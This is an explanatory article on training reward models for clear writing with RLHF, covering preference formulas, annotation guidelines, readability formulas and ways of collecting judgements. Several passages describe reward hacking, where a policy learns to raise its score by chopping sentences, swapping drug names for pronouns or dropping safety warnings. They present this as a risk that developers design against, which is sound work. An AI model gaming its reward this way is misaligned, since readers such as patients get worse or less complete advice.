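# Reward models for clear and readable text: collecting human judgements, training on them, and protecting accuracy

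## What a reward model for clarity is and where it sits in training

A reward model for clarity is a program that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how clear people would judge the response to be. Developers build it to train a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to write text that is easier to follow. Nobody has a formula for clear writing, but people can compare two answers to the same question and pick the clearer one. The reward model learns from a limited set of these choices to score any text, including text that no person has read.

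The reward model is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for each try, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Clarity is a hard goal to specify, and Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to problems with such goals.

### The training loop

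RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Pretraining, the long first stage, does not produce such a model. It trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. In Lambert's example, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then runs on into governors, an executive order and the calendar. Developers therefore train the pretrained model further on example questions with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The result is the starting point for the policy, the model that RLHF will train to write.

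Suppose developers want a model to write clearer explanations. They take a prompt, such as "Why does ice float?", and have the policy write two answers, which differ because sampling involves chance. A person picks the clearer one. After collecting thousands of these choices across many prompts, the developers train the reward model. Usually they take a copy of the instruction-tuned model, add a small layer that outputs a number, and train the whole model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

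The policy then answers a new batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers in place of a human judge. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. Each answer gets a single score, with no indication of which sentences raised or lowered it.

Without a restraint, this last step can go badly wrong. The developers fitted the reward model to answers from the starting policy, and its scores are a poor guide to text unlike those answers. Training hard enough on the score can push the policy into exactly that territory, where the score keeps climbing while the writing gets worse. This is over-optimisation, and the usual guard against it is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*,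 used, the policy trains on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy produces this answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have produced it. If training has made an answer twenty times as probable, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so practitioners call this a KL penalty. Raising β keeps the policy closer to the starting model's way of writing, which leaves it less room to change in ways that raise the score.

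RLHF is now one stage among several. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used about 10,000 instruction examples, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open recipe from 2024, uses about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs. Its last stage uses about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, instead of a reward model. As a rough division, Lambert says that models learn format from instruction tuning and style from preference training, and that verifiable rewards improve performance on problems with checkable answers. Clarity would then belong to preference training, although a developer can also add a clarity score to the reward in the verifiable-rewards stage.

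Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This is a drawback when training for clarity, because developers can test a separate reward model before they train anything on it, and can weigh its scores against a reward for accuracy.

### From two scores to a probability

A judge's choice is A or B, whereas the reward model outputs numbers. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects the two:

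P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.4, the difference d is 0.8. The reward model then predicts that a judge will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69, or about 69 times in 100.

Developers fit the scores by comparing this prediction with the judge's actual choice. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. A larger error also produces a larger correction to the scores, proportional to 0.31 if the judge chose A and to 0.69 if the judge chose B. Training repeats this over all the pairs, each time slightly raising the chosen answer's score and lowering the other's.

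The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69 as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. A score of 1.2 therefore means that an answer is clearer than one to the same prompt that scores 0.4, not that it is "fairly clear" on its own.

The formula also gives each answer a single score for all judges. If half the judges always choose A and the other half always choose B, the best-fitting scores are equal, just as they would be if nobody could tell the answers apart. This is a serious limitation for a quality like clarity, which depends on what the reader already knows.

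### Clarity, readability, tone, comprehension and legibility

Whoever writes the question that judges will answer has to distinguish between "clear", "readable" and "easy to understand", even though these mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech.

Clarity is how easily the intended reader can tell what a text means. A patient can understand "Take the white tablet at breakfast", but "Take it as before, with the other one" is clear only to a patient who already knows which tablets the writer had in mind.

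Readability concerns only the words and sentences, not what they convey, and a formula can estimate it without a reader. The Gunning Fog index adds the average sentence length in words to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies by 0.4 to give an approximate number of years of schooling. This score has little to do with clarity. The comments on *superhuman articulacy as an llm safety target*, a post about the writing of coding agents (models that carry out long programming tasks), include a sentence that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu had reported as output from Anthropic's Claude Fable: "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang". With eight words, counting "slim-scan" as one, and none of three or more syllables, it scores 3.2, or about three years of schooling, yet hardly anyone outside that coding session could say what it means.

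Tone is the attitude a text conveys. Lambert gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful before giving much the same advice. Both are clear, but a reader might strongly prefer one over the other.

Comprehension is what the reader has understood, and measuring it takes a question or a task. A tester can ask the patient with the white tablet what to do after missing breakfast, and mark the answer right or wrong. A patient can call a leaflet clear and still get this wrong. A reward model trained on opinions of clarity predicts those opinions, and developers need a separate test of whether readers better understand the texts that are rated clearer.

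Legibility is how reliably a reader can check whether a text is correct. "The dose is 300 mg" is clear, but it gives the reader nothing to check. "The dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, so 300 mg for a 60 kg adult" lets the reader redo the multiplication and catch a mistake. Some researchers use the word more loosely, to mean that a person can understand the text at all. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* uses it this way. It reports that several models, including DeepSeek's R1, often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before they give a coherent final answer.

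Truth is a further matter again. "The dose is 3,000 mg" is exactly as clear as the correct sentence.

### One overall preference, or clarity alone

Most RLHF data records only which answer was preferred overall. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. It may be clearer, safer, more helpful or less wrong, and the data does not record which of these reasons decided the choice.

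Suppose judges choose between answers on overall quality, weighing clarity and accuracy equally, and answer A is one point clearer than B but two points less accurate. A's overall score is then one point lower, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 27% chance of winning, so most such comparisons record the less clear answer as the better one. With enough varied pairs, a reward model can still learn that judges like clarity, but only with the weight the judges gave it relative to everything else. Developers cannot raise that weight afterwards, because the overall score has no separate part for clarity. The Interconnects essay *Why AI writing is mid* makes a similar complaint about style, that preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other qualities against one another, which makes it harder for any single quality to stand out.

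The alternative is to ask judges only which answer is easier to understand, regardless of which is more correct or pleasant. This gives developers a separate clarity score that they can inspect and weight as they choose. However, judges have difficulty separating clarity from other qualities. They may well find an answer confusing because they think it is wrong, and a warm answer may seem clearer to them than a curt one with the same content, so clarity labels can still partly reflect accuracy and tone.

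A clean clarity score has a different weakness because it does not penalize false or empty answers. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a mild version of this when they asked judges only about style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty can do that because it keeps the policy close to a model that already wrote coherent text, but it does not check facts. A commenter on the articulacy post objects that when the truth is unwelcome, a model can clearly state either the truth or a welcome falsehood, and a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) for clear writing cannot distinguish them. The objection is sound against a clarity score used alone, but it is weaker when a separate accuracy reward is also used and catches the falsehood.

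### From style experiments to complaints about frontier models

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used RLHF to train agents to play Atari games, based on people's choices between clips of play. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, training a model to write cheerful or vividly descriptive prose and to summarise articles. InstructGPT turned it into a general method for training language models, with one overall preference as the target. From 2023, annotators rated separate attributes of a response for datasets such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer. By then researchers were already grading chat benchmarks with model judges, which are language models that compare or score texts in place of people. From 2025, developers increasingly combined these judges with rubrics to supply the reward in training.

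Interest revived in 2026 because many people complained that the most capable models had become harder to read. The articulacy post, which reports one user's experience, describes coding agents that invent jargon such as "3-submission backtest budget", use several names for one thing, and write in shorthand that makes sense only to someone who has followed every step. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that certain features that slow readers down were more common in text from nine recent models than in human writing, though they measured texts and did not test readers.

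Readability formulas can give the opposite result. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports an average Gunning Fog score of 9.8 for human text and 3.6 for text from DeepSeek, with most of the other models also well below the human figure. The comparison is loose because the models and the kinds of text were different, but the results need not conflict, since the slim-scan sentence would have scored even lower.

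Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is easier to understand and puts key information earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Arena, a platform where users compare anonymous answers from different models, found that average sentence length fell from 12.14 words in Opus 5 to 10.03 in Opus 5.5, while the average answer grew from 453 words to 481. The Romanian technology site Playtech reported these figures in *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*. They measure readability and length, but don't show whether anyone understands the newer model better.

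An Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude has explained why its writing got worse, according to *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. After Opus 4.6, he said, training concentrated more on mathematics and code, and the models also got a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models, which have far more working memory than people do. The resulting prose was too dense for humans. On his account, the more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward concise explanations that people can easily follow.

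## Writing down what the judges are to judge

Before judges can pick the clearer of two answers, someone has to write the question they will answer. "Which answer is clearer?" looks good enough until it meets a real pair. Suppose the prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Ibuprofen is a common painkiller, and warfarin is a drug that people take, often for years, to prevent blood clots. Someone writing for a patient might answer:

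> Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin unless your doctor has told you to. Warfarin makes your blood slower to clot, and ibuprofen can make your stomach bleed, so taking both can cause serious bleeding. Ask your pharmacist whether paracetamol would suit you instead. If your stools turn black or you vomit blood, get medical help at once.

Someone writing for a pharmacist might answer:

> This combination is best avoided where possible. Ibuprofen impairs platelet function and damages the stomach lining, so bleeding risk rises even when the INR is in range. If an NSAID is essential, the patient should take it with a PPI, at the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, and be monitored for bleeding.

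A pharmacist knows that the INR is a blood-test result showing how slowly blood clots, that ibuprofen is one of the anti-inflammatory painkillers called NSAIDs, and that a PPI reduces stomach acid. A pharmacist can therefore use the second answer more quickly, and the first includes a sentence on something every pharmacist learned as a student. Many patients on warfarin know their INR, but few would understand "gastric mucosa".

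A pharmacist and a patient will probably disagree about this pair, and both will have answered the question correctly, because the question doesn't specify a reader and each judge assumes a different one. The question also doesn't specify how to treat missing content. Only the first answer lists warning signs and only the second mentions dose, and a judge could reasonably treat either omission as a lack of clarity or as a separate matter.

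### The HelpSteer definitions

One remedy is to define the terms. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes the guidelines that about 200 contractors in the United States used to rate answers from an NVIDIA model. They scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Clarity has no scale of its own, and coherence is the closest.

Under these guidelines, a coherent answer is consistent in content and style, does not contradict itself, has a logic that a person can follow, and does not repeat information. An answer often has some of these properties but not others. For example, it may be free of contradiction but make no sense to its reader, or it may be clear but change from formal to chatty halfway through. A score of 2 for coherence therefore does not show which fault the annotator found.

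Repetition also causes a problem, because the definition mentions it but the descriptions of the five scores do not. A leaflet that warns against ibuprofen at the top and again at the bottom does not meet the definition, yet it fits the description of a 4, which requires clear, consistent writing that is not challenging to follow. Two careful annotators could therefore give it different scores, and both could cite the guidelines in support.

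The average coherence score was also close to the maximum, at 3.30 out of 4. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues used the same attributes to rate answers from stronger models, and the average rose to 3.64. They concluded that coherence was no longer a challenge for such models. That may be true of coherence as they defined it, but an answer gets the top score once it is "not challenging" to follow, so the scale cannot separate an answer that takes some effort from one that takes almost none. Most comparisons of clarity between current models depend on that distinction.

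Complexity mixes the language of an answer with the knowledge needed to write it. The annotators' definition concerns vocabulary and sentence structure, from words that children understand to the professional language of a lawyer or doctor. The lower three scores follow this definition and depend on who could understand the answer, but the upper two depend mainly on who could have written it. A 3 means that a student of the subject could have, and a 4 that an expert could have. A child could read most of the patient's answer about ibuprofen, which suggests a 0 or a 1, but writing it safely takes a pharmacist's knowledge, which suggests a 3 or a 4.

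Wang and colleagues trained a model on these scores so that users could request simpler or more complex answers. Its low-complexity answer to a question about what gravity is describes a force that pulls things together, keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. Its high-complexity answer includes the curvature of spacetime. These are different explanations, so rewording one would not produce the other. A developer who asks for lower complexity to get clearer wording may therefore also get less content.

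Annotators scored verbosity by comparing an answer's length with what the user would expect. "Yes" is a succinct reply to a yes-or-no question, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Allowing for the prompt in this way is sensible, but the guidelines give the top verbosity score to any very long answer, whether its length comes from repetition or rich detail. Repetition and detail have opposite effects on clarity. Explaining "INR" in half a sentence makes an answer easier for a patient to understand, while saying everything twice makes it more tiresome to read.

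The worked examples in the guidelines help annotators tell the attributes apart where the definitions do not. In one, the task is to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences, and the first answer only copies the passage's opening sentence. It is labelled 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence. This shows annotators that a useless answer can still be perfectly clear, which is not stated outright in the definition of coherence.

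Even so, new cases kept turning up. During work on HelpSteer2, the team and its vendor had to decide whether coherence includes consistency with earlier turns of the conversation. At first, annotators agreed less about coherence than about any other attribute. Nobody foresees every such case, so it makes sense to try an instruction on a few dozen pairs before paying for thousands.

Another way to define good writing is to list faults. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) does this for its writing-quality reward models, defining good writing as writing with not too many peculiar words or phrases, fewer clichés, no needless ornament and no overly sweet, polished tone. Faults are easier to point to than virtues, and two judges who disagree can discuss the same phrase. The list suits creative writing, for which the paper's benchmark was made, but it can miss unclear writing. The pharmacist's answer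 has no clichés, ornament or sweetness, yet most patients wouldn't understand it. An instruction about clarity needs to list different faults, such as using a term the reader has never met.

### Leaving it to a formula

If words like "coherent" are so slippery, a developer might prefer to skip the judges and compute a readability score. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, which dates from research for the US Navy in 1975, is among the best known. It estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

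grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 1.6 syllables per word and 20 words per sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 7.8 + 18.88 − 15.59, or about 11.1. Cutting every sentence in half, to an average of 10 words, lowers the first term to 3.9 and the grade to about 7.2. The grade drops by almost four school years even though the words are no easier than before.

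A person editing a leaflet would probably notice if the cuts had spoiled the sense. A policy in training, rewarded for a low grade, has no such check. The first sentence of the patient's answer, "Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin unless your doctor has told you to", has 16 words and 23 syllables, for a grade of 7.6. Here is a version that a policy could learn to produce:

> Do not take ibuprofen. You are on warfarin. Your doctor may have told you to.

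This has a grade of 2.9, but it is worse than the original. Without "unless", the doctor's permission is no longer an exception to the rule, and "told you to" could refer to either drug. Replacing the drug names in the original sentence with pronouns, "it" for ibuprofen and "that" for warfarin, lowers the grade nearly as much, from 7.6 to 3.9. This is because the formula penalises long words, even when they are the drug names printed on the boxes in the patient's cupboard.

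Technical shorthand also gets a low grade, as the slim-scan sentence did on the Fog index. "If an NSAID is essential, add a PPI" scores about 6.7, lower than the patient's sentence, even with PPI counted as three syllables.

Wang and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade as an automatic stand-in for complexity and treated a higher grade as better, whereas a developer training for clarity would want a lower one. Some evidence suggests that the grade tracks their complexity labels. When they left those labels out of training, the average grade of the model's answers fell from 8.7 to 8.0, a larger drop than when they left out any other single attribute. But when they kept the labels and turned up the requested complexity, the grade rose only from 8.5 to 9.1. Either the writing changed very little or the formula missed much of the change. They did not have people rate those answers for complexity,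 so it is hard to know which.

The second and third answers in the blue-light example, both proper two-sentence summaries, allow a very small comparison between the formula and human labels. The guidelines give the second answer a complexity of 3 and the third a complexity of 2, but the formula ranks them the other way, with grades of about 12 and 13. One pair proves little, and the complexity labels have their own problems, but it shows that a developer who swaps one measure for the other may be training towards something different.

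They used an even stranger stand-in for coherence, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text. Leaving out the coherence labels raised perplexity from 2.88 to 2.97, while leaving out the verbosity labels raised it to 3.72. Perplexity in those answers therefore had less to do with what annotators called coherence than with what they called verbosity.

Sentence length and syllable counts also miss much of what makes a sentence hard. Clark and colleagues found that models overuse denominal verbs, which are nouns used as verbs, as in "gate the release". Models also overuse reduced object relative clauses, as in "the tablets the nurse gave you" instead of "the tablets that the nurse gave you". Leaving out "that" makes the sentence harder but one word shorter, so a measure based only on sentence length would rate it as easier. The models also used rare word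 sequences more often than people did, and these can consist entirely of short, common words. The differences from human writing were smaller when the comparison used student essays, and they varied between models, so a fixed list of suspect constructions would not make a dependable reward either.

A readability formula is still useful for monitoring training. If the average grade level falls sharply while judges see no improvement, the policy has probably learned to chop up its sentences. This risk is a reason to record the grade level but leave it out of the reward.

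### Criteria that are too easy to count

Human judging can have the same fault as the formula if developers write criteria that require no judgement. Sun (2026), in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*, a newsletter post that accompanied her essay for *The Atlantic*, describes a "Writing Evaluator" at Scale AI, the data company that also supplied the HelpSteer annotators. The evaluator had to assess tone by counting exclamation marks, and to grade fan fiction for factual accuracy.

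A company might want a rule that limits exclamation marks because two people counting them will get the same number, and a manager can check their work in seconds. But suppose the rule allows one exclamation mark, and the better of two answers contains two. A judge who follows the rule has to choose the answer she thinks is worse. The data records her choice as a judgement about tone, so a reward model trained on many such choices learns to predict the rule rather than what judges think of the tone.

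Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, use two standard terms from educational testing to describe the general problem. Reliability is whether a test gives the same result each time, and validity is whether the result means what the tester wants it to mean. In their example, different markers would give a pupil the same score on a ten-word spelling test, but the score would reveal little about how well the pupil writes. Criteria that rely too much on counting are dangerous because they produce excellent agreement, and a developer who checks only agreement will think the data is good. The damage is more direct when developers use the rubric as a reward, because no judge is then involved who might object.

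Sun thinks the problem is fixable, because companies could choose people with a feel for prose to write their rubrics. She points to a 2023 project by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, in which literary agents, professors and creative-writing students drew up 14 criteria for short stories. One is whether the story's turns are both surprising and appropriate. Another is whether every character feels developed, rather than there only to serve the plot. Judges can't count either quality, but the second criterion describes a failure they can recognise, so it guides them far more than "good characterisation" would. Sun says expert judges agreed well when they used the criteria.

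The same form of criterion can be used for medical advice, although readers of a leaflet, unlike readers of fiction, don't need surprises. "No sentence longer than 20 words" can be counted but has the same weakness as the formula. "Easy to understand" is vague. "This reader would have to go back and reread to find out which drug 'it' means" describes a specific failure and still leaves the judge to decide whether it happened.

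### An instruction for the ibuprofen question

The following draft is for judges comparing answers written for the patient:

> A patient asked: "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" The patient is an adult with no medical training who reads English easily. They have the ibuprofen in front of them and must decide whether to take it. Choose the answer that this patient could more easily understand well enough to act on after one reading. Unfamiliar terms, an "it" that could mean either drug, and missing steps in the reasoning all make advice harder to understand. Decide which answer would give this patient less trouble overall, rather than adding up these problems. Ignore whether the advice is medically correct, because a pharmacist will check that separately. Ignore how warm or polite the answer is. Ignore length and layout unless they make the meaning easier or harder to find,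 and ignore advice you think is missing unless the gap makes the rest hard to understand.

For the pharmacist's version, only the description of the reader and the purpose has to change: "The reader is a pharmacist who has the patient's records open and has to decide what to tell the patient." The same judges may then reasonably reverse their choice, because a pharmacist knows the term "NSAID" and is only slowed down by an explanation of what warfarin does. Developers should store the description of the reader with each choice, so that such reversals aren't mistaken for noise.

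The reader's purpose for reading matters as much as who the reader is. A patient deciding whether to take a tablet needs the warning not to take it first, but the same patient, if only curious why two common medicines shouldn't be taken together, might find an answer clearer if it starts with how blood clots.

Judges are most likely to fail to follow the last paragraph of the instruction. Telling them that a pharmacist will check the facts may help, because a judge who believes no one else will catch a dangerous answer is unlikely to choose it for its clarity. Another developer could decide differently about the line on missing advice. That line keeps completeness out of the clarity score, so answers that include the warning signs need to be rewarded some other way.

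A trial before the main collection can test whether judges follow the instruction to ignore accuracy, preferably using harmless subjects. One trial pair can set "Ice floats because it is heavier than water", which is false but clear, beside a true but tangled explanation, with the instruction adapted to suit. Judges who are ignoring accuracy should choose the false one. If most of them don't, their labels still partly reflect accuracy, and the instruction needs rewriting. A second pair can use the same explanation twice, with a friendly opening line added to one copy. If judges choose the friendly copy much more than half the time, tone is affecting their clarity labels too.

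## Collecting the judgements

Once the instruction is ready, the developer has to decide how judges will apply it. Judges can choose the clearer of two answers, rate a single answer on a scale, mark the words that gave them trouble, or edit the answer until it reads clearly. Marking and editing take longer than choosing or rating, but only they record what was wrong with the text.

### Choosing and rating

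Most reward models learn from choices, because the Bradley-Terry formula needs only a winner and a loser. A choice between two texts doesn't show how much better the winner was, and the judge has to read both. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four texts and asked for the best. The judge then reads the prompt only once, and each choice shows that one text beat three others, although not how those three compare. In early experiments they had asked for an absolute score, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

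In principle, ratings contain more information than comparisons, since a 6 against a 3 suggests a bigger gap than a 5 against a 4. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two formats pick the same winner. They took 500 pairs of short responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and hired 26 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated each response separately from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Both groups had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The response with the higher rating should also win the comparison, but the ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of the pairs.

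That figure overstates the conflict between the formats. They picked opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs and the same winner in 27.3%. In another 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives 63.1%. This second figure should be higher because each format's result pools several people's judgements, but much of the apparent conflict may still be ordinary disagreement between judges.

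Some of the disagreement between choices and ratings seems to come from the format. In one pair, people comparing the responses preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while people rating each response separately marked the dense one down for being dense. The format also affected the final test. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on choices and another on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the results with a reference model's responses, the choice-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, too close to show which model was better. A developer who collects choices should therefore not rely on choices alone to test the result.

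For judging clarity, having people choose between two responses is probably still a better default than having them rate each one. Ratings of strong models bunch near the top of the scale, as they did for coherence in HelpSteer2, and in this experiment ratings produced ties in 40.8% of pairs, compared with 30.9% for direct choices. Ties cost as much to collect as any other judgement, but Bradley-Terry training has to discard them. The 6,000 human judgements cost $1,000 at $18 an hour, or 17 cents and about half a minute each, for responses that averaged around 50 words.

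### Marking and editing

Ordinary readers can mark the parts of a text that confuse them. For example, a patient reading a pharmacist's answer about ibuprofen can mark "INR" and "PPI" without knowing what to write instead. Editing requires someone who can write, but it produces a better text as well as showing where the original was unclear.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, collected both edits and scores. They recruited 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to work on 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, that three language models had written. The writers highlighted phrases, replaced or deleted them, and assigned each problem to one of seven categories, such as cliché or poor sentence structure. They then scored the original and edited versions of each paragraph from 1 to 10. The resulting dataset, LAMP, contains 8,035 edits. Awkward wording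 was the most common reason for an edit, at 28%, followed by poor sentence structure at 20%.

Writers usually spent three hours on a batch of 25 paragraphs, each about 200 words long, and earned $100 for it. That is about seven minutes and $4 a paragraph, far more than a choice costs. But writers made about eight edits per paragraph, so finding, labelling and repairing each fault cost only about 50 cents.

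Editors differ as much as other judges do. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about six each. The overlap between the phrases they marked averaged 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap. Their scores varied even more. One writer's median score for the original paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers rescaled each writer's scores before comparing them. Developers who collect ratings need a similar correction, but the correction assumes that every judge saw texts of about the same average quality.

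An edit also creates a preference pair, with the edited text as the winner. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* uses 1,282 such pairs from LAMP. It argues that two separately generated texts may differ in many ways at once, or be equally bad, and the judge still has to pick one. An edited text keeps much of the original, so it is easier to tell which changes made it better. However, nobody chose between the two versions, so the label depends on the assumption that editing helped. In a separate comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers mostly preferred text edited by other writers over the unedited version, which supports this assumption.

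They preferred it as creative writing, but may not have found it clearer. Many of the edits removed clichés or added vivid detail. A developer who wants data on clarity would need categories like "unfamiliar term" and "unclear pronoun". The intended readers should probably mark the problems before an editor fixes them, because a professional writer can easily miss a term that a patient wouldn't understand.

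### Eye movements

Readers also show where a text is difficult without being asked, by looking longer at some words and going back to others. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) describes GazeReward, a system that adds this kind of signal to a reward model. Along with the text, the model receives up to five numbers for each word or piece of a word, including the total time readers spend on it and how many times their eyes stop there. The paper reports that this raised accuracy in predicting human preferences by more than 10%.

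Two existing models predicted the numbers from the text, though, without tracking anyone's eyes as they read those responses. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues give practical reasons for this: precise eye-tracking equipment is expensive, gaze data raises privacy concerns, and there is no human reader to track when a reward model scores new text. But such a prediction cannot show that a particular response confused someone. At best it reflects what the prediction models learned from people reading other texts. That may well help a reward model, but the gain was in predicting general preferences, which is little evidence about clarity.

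Eye tracking would be more useful for checking judges than for collecting training data. A study of a few dozen readers could show whether the answers that judges call clearer cause less rereading. However, readers can look at a word for a long time because it interests them as well as because they find it difficult.

### The CLEAR corpus

The best example of a large collection of judgements about ease of understanding is the CommonLit Ease of Readability (CLEAR) corpus. *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability* (Crossley, Heintz and colleagues, 2022) describes its 4,724 excerpts from stories and factual texts, which are suitable for American pupils from about eight to eighteen years old. Most excerpts are between 140 and 200 words long. Teachers saw two excerpts side by side and chose the one a student would find easier to understand. Each teacher received a $50 gift card for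 comparing 100 pairs.

A website paired the excerpts and assigned their left-right positions at random, and made teachers take a break after every 20 pairs. To remove people who appeared to be clicking without reading, the researchers excluded anyone who averaged less than ten seconds per pair or chose the same side more than 70% of the time. With random placement, a careful judge picks the left-hand text about 50 times in 100 and would almost never reach 70 by luck. The exclusions left 1,116 of the 1,198 teachers who finished, with 111,347 comparisons.

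Each excerpt appeared in about 46 comparisons with many different excerpts, so Crossley and colleagues could fit a single Bradley-Terry model to the whole collection and place every excerpt on one scale, from about −3.5 for the hardest to 1.5 for the easiest. Literary texts averaged −0.66 and informational texts −1.27. Under the model, that 0.61 difference means a teacher would pick a typical literary text as easier than a typical informational one about 65% of the time.

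To check the scores, the researchers randomly split the comparisons in half and fitted scores to each half separately. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63. A standard correction for the halved data suggests a reliability of about 0.77 for the full set. That is reliable enough to compare groups of texts, but two excerpts with similar scores could easily be in the wrong order.

Learning Commons' *Student-facing Text* adds expert annotations to part of CLEAR and uses the result as a benchmark for AI-generated text. Developers should be careful about training on CLEAR, however. A teacher who finds a story easier than a passage about chemistry may be responding to the subject, the vocabulary or the sentences. This doesn't matter to a school choosing what to assign, but a policy that has to explain chemistry can't make its answer clearer by switching to an easier subject.

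### Content-matched pairs

The same problem arises even when both texts answer the same question. Suppose a patient has asked about ibuprofen and warfarin, and judges compare two answers. This is the short one:

> Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin. Ask your pharmacist for another painkiller.

The longer one is the earlier answer for patients, without its sentence about paracetamol:

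> Do not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin unless your doctor has told you to. Warfarin makes your blood slower to clot, and ibuprofen can make your stomach bleed, so taking both can cause serious bleeding. If your stools turn black or you vomit blood, get medical help at once.

Most patients would find the short answer to the ibuprofen question easier to read. A judge who follows the instruction to ignore missing advice should choose it too. But the reward model learns only from the two texts and the judge's choice, and the most obvious difference between the texts is that the rejected answer contains the warning signs. After enough pairs like this, a policy can raise its clarity score by leaving warnings out. A reward for accuracy may not prevent this, because an answer can omit a warning without saying anything false.

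Content-matched pairs avoid this by giving both answers the same facts. The developer first lists what both answers must include. For the longer answer above, the list has five items: the advice not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has said so, warfarin's effect on clotting, ibuprofen's effect on the stomach, the risk of serious bleeding from taking both, and the two signs that call for immediate help. A pharmacist checks this list once, before anyone writes a second version.

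A writer or a language model then produces another answer from the list, changing only the wording and the order. A first attempt might say that ibuprofen "is best avoided" with warfarin. Someone now has to compare each answer with the list in both directions. Going from the list to the answer catches missing facts, and going from the answer to the list catches additions. The checker also has to compare how strongly each version makes a claim. "Best avoided" is weaker than "do not take", so this attempt fails, and the writer corrects it:

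> You must not take ibuprofen while on warfarin unless your doctor tells you to. Warfarin slows the clotting of your blood and ibuprofen can make your stomach bleed, so taking both can cause serious bleeding. If you have black stools or vomit blood, you need medical help at once.

This version has 50 words and the original has 51, so judges can't be choosing by length. If they prefer the original, it is probably because the instruction comes first and the sentences are easier to follow. The reward model should learn to favour those qualities.

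The developer randomises the order of the pairs and which version appears on the left, and doesn't tell judges which version is expected to win. The developer also varies how the versions are produced, because if one model writes all the plain versions and another writes all the tangled ones, the reward model can learn to recognise which model wrote the text.

Definitions are a borderline case. Explaining that the INR is a blood-test result gives a patient a new fact, but forbidding explanations would remove one of the best ways to make a text clearer. A workable rule is to allow explanations of terms that both versions use and to treat any other new information as an added claim.

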